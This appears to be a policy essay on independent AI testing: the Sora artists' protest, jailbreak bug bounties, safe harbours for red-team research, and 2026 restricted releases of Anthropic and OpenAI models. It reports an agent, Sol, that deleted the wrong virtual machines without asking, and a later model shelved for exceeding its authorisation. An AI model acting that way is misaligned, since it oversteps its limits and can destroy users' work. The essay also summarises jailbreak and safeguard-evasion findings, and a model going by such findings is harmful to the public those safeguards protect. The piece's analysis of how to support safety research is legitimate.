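On 26 November 2024, a group of artists opened Sora, an unreleased OpenAI model that makes videos from written descriptions, to anyone who visited a page on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given about 300 artists free early access, and the protesters' page passed visitors' requests to OpenAI's servers. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, called this much less damaging than a leak of the model itself. OpenAI cut off access after about three hours. Elwes (2024), one of the protest's organisers, reports in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* that visitors had made 217 videos by then.

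In an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was using them to persuade the public that Sora was good for artists. They objected that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, while a few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. They did not oppose AI as an artistic tool.

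OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or use Sora. It said hundreds of artists had helped it choose features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them with free access, grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company's only requirements were that artists use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details during development. The two accounts are compatible, because artists were free not to use Sora but needed permission to show any video they made with it.

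OpenAI suspended access for all the artists, including those who had no complaint, while it investigated. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reported that more than 600 people had signed the letter by the next day. The protesters gave up their access and, according to Elwes, any part in OpenAI's future programmes. When Artnet asked whether they feared repercussions, they declined to answer. OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers that December.

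### When free testing is a fair bargain

The artists gave OpenAI reports of faults, examples of what Sora could do, and publicity. In return they got a free tool, some influence over its design, and a head start on other artists.

Suppose an illustrator who normally charges $60 an hour spends 30 hours, or $1,800 worth of time, using a preview. If they were going to make a short film anyway and the preview saves them $3,000 in animation costs, they benefit even if they also report a few faults. If they instead spend those hours working through a list of prompts that the developer wants checked, they are doing a tester's job without pay.

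The approval rule made the deal worse for the artists, who gained little from early access if they could not show their films to clients until OpenAI approved them or released Sora. The rule also let OpenAI hold back videos that went wrong, which gave the public a flattering picture of Sora. OpenAI had a fair reason to block some videos, such as realistic fakes of living people, but it could have limited its veto to those.

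Saving money was probably not the main reason OpenAI left the artists unpaid. At the illustrator's rate, 30 hours from each of 300 artists would have cost $540,000, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford. Payment would have brought deadlines and duties that some artists would not have wanted. Free testing seems fair when volunteers know the terms beforehand, work mostly on their own projects, can leave without penalty, and may say publicly what they think of the product. By the protesters' account, the Sora programme did not let artists speak freely about the product. It may also have failed to make the terms clear beforehand, since the protesters said the programme was not what OpenAI had promised.

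Artists are also an odd choice of red-teamers, because people whom a company invites to make beautiful films have little reason to fake videos of strangers. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released a Sora app with upgraded technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that within about a day, users were sharing clips that got past its protections against using a person's likeness without permission. The app came ten months after the protest, so this doesn't show that the artists had missed the fault.

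### What bug bounties pay

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer one for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information.

| | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty Program |
|---|---|---|
| Terms as of | 9 July 2026 | 16 March 2026 |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Task | Beat OpenAI's biosafety challenge | Get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions |
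| Model | GPT-5.6; GPT-5.5 only until 27 July | The latest, most advanced model, with its filters |
| Entry | By application | By application |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement |

OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Anthropic has also raised its reward from the up to $15,000 it offered in August 2024, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

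These sums are less generous than they look, because most participants earn nothing. If 100 researchers each spend 40 hours on OpenAI's challenge and one of them wins the $50,000, the average pay is $12.50 an hour. OpenAI also commissions work from a network of selected red-teamers, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A developer that pays for testers' time gets a report even when they find nothing, whereas one that offers a bounty may not learn how hard the unsuccessful researchers tried.

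The programmes that offer rewards also require secrecy. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's spring programme, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Such secrecy is hard to justify once a jailbreak has stopped working.

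Both companies also run bounties with a wider scope, but these mostly exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for faults such as an attacker's text taking over a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, while OpenAI's ordinary security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. A takeover must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous faults. If a criminal emailed 1,000 agents an attack that works 10% of the time, it would still take over about 100 of them.

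In its security bounty, Anthropic treats reports about previews and betas as "non-core" for a month after release, which presumably means a lower reward. New features tend to have many bugs that staff already know about, so paying the full reward for each report might be wasteful. But the rule gives researchers less reason to examine a preview in its first weeks, when finding a bug could protect the most future users.

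### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who want to choose their own questions and publish the answers usually have to use the models as ordinary customers, which can put them in breach of contract. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the clause makes no exception for research.

Suppose a university laboratory pays OpenAI $3,000 a year and wants to test whether a model will give instructions for self-harm when someone asks in a rare language. The test requires trying to get past the model's safeguards, and succeeding breaks the contract. OpenAI may then suspend the laboratory's access, which would also stop unrelated projects that depend on the account.

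The laboratory could also owe money. OpenAI's contract normally excludes claims for indirect losses, but that exclusion doesn't protect a customer who breaks this clause. The laboratory's total liability would usually be capped at the $3,000 it paid. The cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, however, and OpenAI could argue that deliberately defeating a safeguard counts as that. The laboratory must also indemnify OpenAI, without a cap, if a third party brings a claim related to the forbidden use. A large bill seems unlikely for a careful study, so the suspension is the more realistic threat.

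Researchers also face two risks under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Lawyers disagree about how far either law applies to tricking an AI model with words, and a researcher may not be able to afford a court case to settle the question.

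Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere treated such research. None of the seven offered comprehensive protection. The researchers knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

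Much of the paper's other evidence came from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They acknowledged that this left out anyone whom the rules had deterred from doing research at all. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so it did not always stop work that the contract banned. But a researcher planning a two-year project can't rely on a company to keep enforcing its rules loosely.

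The paper proposed two voluntary safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting faults. It would also waive any conflicting terms and treat the research as authorised access. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. Researchers need both promises because a developer can end a project by closing an account, without going to court.

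### What developers and governments have adopted

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper. In July 2024, its bounty rules promised a safe harbour for research on model faults that followed OpenAI's policy. These protections covered only part of what the paper had asked for. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by several of the same researchers, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

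In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if a third party brings a claim against them. HackerOne named no adopters in the announcement. Its older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, applies to new programmes by default, but clients must opt in to the AI version.

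Anthropic had apparently not chosen it by May 2026, when the relevant field in its public programme's record was empty. Its policy promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into its infrastructure and code, but puts jailbreaks out of scope and lets Anthropic alone decide what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticised that last condition in 2024. Anthropic does invite anyone who finds a jailbreak to report it by email. That doesn't give researchers permission to look for jailbreaks, though Anthropic would look bad if it sued people who sent the reports it had asked for.

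The US government has offered researchers partial protection. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of whether a chatbot is biased, for example, may have nothing to do with security. In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against exempting this kind of AI research from Section 1201 of US copyright law, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over accounts rather than from the law.

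The EU's Code of Practice goes further for developers that sign it. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. The Code also limits how long a developer can delay publication. But the promise not to retaliate covers evaluators the developer has admitted under its own published criteria, so it may not help a researcher who never applied.

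### Keeping misuse out

The main objection to safe harbours is that a malicious user could claim to be a researcher. A developer that sees an account repeatedly asking how to make a virus more infectious can't tell what the user intends. If it has promised not to suspend researchers, it may hesitate to suspend the account even when it should.

Longpre and colleagues would base protection on how researchers behave rather than on their stated job. Researchers would have to report faults promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection. The promise of protection would bind only the developer, so prosecutors could still charge someone whose tests produced illegal images. HackerOne's version also excludes extortion, such as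 demanding money to keep a fault secret.

These conditions largely answer the objection to the legal safe harbour. The threat of a claim for breach of contract mostly deters honest people, because someone planning a biological attack under a false name is unlikely to worry about one. The technical safe harbour is riskier because closing an account can stop an attack in progress. For this, the paper suggests that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have access keys that the developer could trace, and would be responsible for their misuse. The alternative is to let the developer suspend an account immediately and give the researcher a fair appeal afterwards.

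Advance approval seems better for tests involving biology or cyberattacks, where someone could do serious harm with a few hours of access. It would suit an independent artist like Southen less well, because he may have no university to vouch for him. For tests of plagiarism or bias, an appeal should be enough, because someone whose account was wrongly protected could do little damage.

### What volunteers and outsiders do to a developer's incentives

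Volunteers are cheap enough to tempt a developer to cut paid testing. If 300 artists each give ten hours, they supply 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one full-time tester's work. But a developer that left a testing post empty as a result would lose a tester it could assign to spend a month on fake videos of politicians, while the volunteers would mostly make what they like.

Uninvited researchers are harder to use as a replacement for paid testers because they usually start after release, choose their own subjects and can't promise to finish by a launch date. They affect testing before release mainly by giving developers who expect outsiders to publish a model's faults a reason to find those faults first.

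This pressure depends on researchers being able to keep their accounts and publish. Developers are unlikely to commission public reports on how closely their models' images resemble other people's films, so people like Southen have to do that work uninvited. Longpre and colleagues also warn that fear of reprisals can push researchers towards milder attacks, so that the most serious faults get the least outside attention.

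## Restricted releases in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

Uninvited researchers usually have to wait until a model is public. A developer can delay public release by giving the model to a small group, then to larger ones, and deciding after each stage whether to continue. OpenAI made this practice, called staged release, widely known in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a leading model to a short list of organisations. Their reasons differed, and the US government had a much larger role in OpenAI's list.

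### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, but published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

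Several research groups got the larger versions of GPT-2 early, and OpenAI summarised their work that November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so releasing the full model after the August version seemed to add little danger from more credible text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, withholding the full model gave little protection because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of it in August.

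Anyone could download GPT-2, and OpenAI could not take back a model once it was downloaded, so it released a different model at each stage. The restricted models of 2026 ran on computers that the developers or their cloud partners controlled. A developer could therefore give more people access to the same model at each stage, and close access if something went wrong. Early users could also, at least in principle, find faults in the same model that everyone else would get.

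### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company thought the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the access programme of that name, said the company did not plan to make the model generally available.

The programme had eleven named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply. Anthropic was discussing the model with American officials, but did not say in its announcement that they had any part in choosing the partners.

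Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, an average of at most about $2 million per organisation. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. If checking one program meant reading ten million tokens and writing two million, it would cost $500, so the free credits would cover up to 200,000 such checks. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

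In return, partners would share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and any repairs it could disclose. Partners were to use the model to find faults in their own software. The announcement did not ask them to look for faults in Mythos Preview itself, though their contracts may have.

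A partner might run the model on the code of its internet routers and get a list of 50 flaws, of which 45 are real. Repairing those 45 is part of testing the routers. That work can be very valuable to the public, but it gives Anthropic little evidence about whether the model is safe to release. The partner also tests the model if it tells Anthropic that five of the reported flaws were not real, or that the model connected to a machine it had no permission to access.

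The findings Anthropic published in April were all about other people's software. Over a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three projects had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them.

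Anthropic thought it needed better filters for dangerous requests before it could release a model this capable to everybody. It planned to try new filters first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. This was sensible, but it meant that public users of that model would do much of the testing needed for a wider release.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the restriction with a different one by launching a larger version of its Cyber Verification Program. Security teams, including those at companies Anthropic had not invited in April, could now apply for one of three levels of access. Each level includes Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model of the same kind. The Glasswing partners moved to the level called Specialized Access.

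### Early access for the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers that let it test their models before release. The arrangement dates from the Biden administration. The testing focuses on national security, particularly cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Because the agreements are voluntary, the Center can warn a developer about what it finds, but they give it no power to stop a release.

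On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that would add to this arrangement. The administration had withdrawn an earlier version only weeks before, after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified set of tests.

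Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to what the order calls "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose. Several news reports instead described this as 30 days before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September and used the whole period, its first trusted partners would get the model on 1 October, and the public would get it later, on a date the order doesn't specify.

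Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or approvals for new models. It also has no provision on publishing the results. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the access is subject to confidentiality rules, so customers may never learn what the government found.

Even a voluntary review can change a developer's plans. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. At the invented $5 million a week used earlier, a full 30-day delay would cost about $21 million. A developer can harmlessly avoid most of that cost by running its own final tests during the same weeks. It could also leave some of the cyber tests to the government, because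 the order does not require it to run them itself.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Later in June, the government acted without a developer's consent. Anthropic had just released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), Anthropic took both offline only days after release. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality.

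Many security experts objected. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, said almost nobody in his industry thought the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, so it had an interest in the findings, but the government had not published evidence that would let outsiders check its view.

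Quartz (2026) reported that by 9 July Fable 5 was available again, while Mythos 5 had returned only for a small number of American organisations. The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive, instead of the voluntary review. Any other developer deciding that month whether to agree to a government "request" would have had this example in mind.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

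On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, after showing the government its plans and the models' abilities. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to, and that it expected to release the models generally within weeks.

About 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also use versions with weaker safeguards.

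Accounts of who chose the partners differ. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. ABC News reported that the Trump administration had approved them, and Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had approved each one individually. Most likely, OpenAI proposed names and officials could object to them, which in practice is close to a right of approval.

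OpenAI listed Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, less than a quarter of Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's announcement offered no free credits. The company's standard terms exclude all liability for previews, though the preview partners may have negotiated better terms.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI said it wanted the preview to test part of the product, namely Sol's safeguards. These could pause an answer while a second model reviewed it, and they sometimes blocked legitimate security work. OpenAI wanted to learn whether they prevented misuse and whether honest customers could still do their jobs. The twenty companies in the preview could help a good deal with the question about honest customers, but much less with the one about misuse, because trusted partners have little reason to attempt it.

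OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it. It said this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It described the preview as a short-term step while it helped the administration design a repeatable process. When the preview began, the deadline for the framework that the executive order called for was still more than a month away.

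The restriction lasted 13 days, during which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July, a source told Axios that the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That night, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. It also began to expand the preview globally beyond the initial twenty organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, so the wider preview lasted about two days. The model launched on the planned day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

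The official's statement is right about the executive order. But Sam Altman told CNBC that the process involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. According to Quartz, he also said federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. A company that has just seen the government force a rival's models off the market may treat such concerns as conditions of release.

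### What the 13 days added

OpenAI published a system card with the preview and another with the public launch, so readers can compare what it reported before and after the restriction. In the table, recall is the share of dangerous examples that the monitoring system caught in OpenAI's tests.

| | Card of 26 June | Card of 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
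| Computing time spent on automated attacks | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Over 700,000 GPU hours |
| Success of the best automated jailbreak after repairs | 0% | 0% |
| Recall for biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Recall for cybersecurity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Recall for users' cyber requests | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Recall for the model's cyber answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Attacks on the safeguards by four private organisations | No separate section | Over a month of testing |
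| Attacks on the safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute | No separate section | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The measured performance of the safeguards hardly changed. OpenAI had finished most of the automated work before the first partner got access and had already reported tests by METR and Apollo Research in the June card. The small changes in the cyber figures could come from adjusting the monitors, perhaps to block fewer honest users, or from a different set of examples.

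The main addition in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) was an account of outside attacks on the safeguards. It says four private organisations had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and tested for over a month. They could read the monitor's reasoning and immediately see how it had classified each attack, which no real attacker could do. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the public launch.

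These testers did not need the preview partners, but they probably benefited from the delay. If OpenAI had launched publicly on 26 June, the testers would have had 17 working days before release, ignoring holidays. The delay gave them up to 26. For a fault that takes 15 working days to find on average, as in the earlier calculation, the extra time would cut the chance of missing it from 32% to 18%. OpenAI could have achieved the same reduction by withholding the model from all customers for 13 days.

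The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before the launch, but the institute expected that further attempts would find similar ones. The restriction still ended, and OpenAI justified the release by arguing that serious harm takes many steps and that its safeguards could stop an attacker at several of them.

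Some of the capability test results were also worrying. Sol completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's and had no active defenders. Irregular found little or no improvement over GPT-5.5. The card's cyber section has no results from the US Center, whose tests were the official reason for the wait.

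Based on the published evidence, the delay probably allowed some extra testing by people who already had the model, but the contribution of the twenty partners is unknown. The card's account of the safeguards does not include how often the partners ran into unnecessary blocks, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of their complaints. According to the card, the cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model. OpenAI may have learned from the preview that users needed this option, or it may have planned it from the start.

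OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a dated list of faults that states who found each one, in which version, and what the company did about it, leaving out the technical details. If the list showed 40 faults found after 26 June, 35 by hired red-teamers and five by preview customers, readers could see that the extra days had mattered more than the customers. They would also need to know OpenAI's planned release date before the government intervened, and which tests it had planned to finish by that date. Otherwise, tests that OpenAI was always going to run could look like a benefit of the restriction.

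### The case for a restricted release

The strongest reason to restrict a model like Mythos Preview is that defenders need time. A flaw that the model finds in a browser is dangerous until the browser's maker fixes it and users install the fix. If attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, attackers may be faster, because they need only one exploitable flaw while defenders have to fix them all.

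How much a head start helps defenders depends on its length. Suppose the maintainers of some widely used programs have 1,000 serious flaws to repair and can manage 50 a week, so the work would take 20 weeks. They would repair about 93 in 13 days, the length of Sol's restriction, and about 570 in the 80 days between the announcements of Mythos Preview and Sol. So a two-week restriction can make sense as a last check on safeguards, but it gives defenders little time for repairs.

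One company's restraint also protects people only until another company catches up. In June, OpenAI claimed that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while using about a third as many output tokens. The claim covers one benchmark and comes from a rival, and the public version of Sol has filters against such work. Still, the claim suggests that Anthropic's partners had a lead of a few months at most. Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread.

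A small first group can also expose faults before they affect many people. OpenAI's staff were such a group for Sol. One employee asked it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one). When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them, and deleted files. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be lost. The mistake affected one researcher, but in a hospital's records it could have done much more harm.

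### The case against it

Restricting a release gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security services, could use Mythos Preview from April, while smaller competitors not on Anthropic's list had to use weaker models. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and repairs to its own software do not help other banks the way repairs by Microsoft or Apple do.

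Anthropic could reply that it chose organisations whose software nearly everyone uses, which is a good rule for protecting the most people. The executive order names a different group, saying that agencies should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. These organisations are less able to protect themselves, but they also have fewer staff to check and repair the flaws a model finds. In spring 2026, OpenAI opened its specialised cyber model to thousands of developers while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few companies, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. The number of users alone cannot show which approach led to more repairs.

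Favouritism is a bigger concern when a government helps to make the list. The Trump administration has clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and the Pentagon has designated the company a national security risk. Altman confirmed in July that talks were continuing about a possible government equity stake in OpenAI. This doesn't prove that politics affected the treatment of either company's models, but officials who may want a share in one developer and are in open conflict with another should not be approving customers in secret. Publishing the criteria and the names would make abuse easier to detect. Anthropic has named eleven partners, which suggests that publishing names is not too dangerous.

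The chosen partners also differ from the people who use the model after release. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one in fifty questions from chemistry teachers, and none of the twenty partners employs a chemistry teacher. No partner will report the problem, however long the preview lasts, and thousands of teachers will run into it on the day of release. Adding a few schools as partners would help more than extending the preview by a month.

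Governments have classified knowledge of how hostile states attack networks, and may test a model on methods that no private evaluator knows about. A developer can't replace those tests with its own. This is the best argument for the Center's agreements, and it applies just as well if the government tests a model without deciding who may buy it.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in the stages described in the opening section. The government and trusted partners got access first, much as in June's executive order. But OpenAI now restricted the advanced cyber functions more tightly than the rest of the model, so people who wanted it for ordinary tasks, such as help with an essay, did not have to wait for the government and the company to agree about those functions.

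Testing of Sol also contributed to Astra. OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods, so discovering an attack during Sol's preview could help protect users of a later model, even if the discovery came too late to protect Sol's users. This kind of benefit requires only good records of what testers found, not a restricted release.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Sol had shown a milder form of this fault when it deleted the wrong virtual machines, but OpenAI had judged such behaviour to be rare and released the model.
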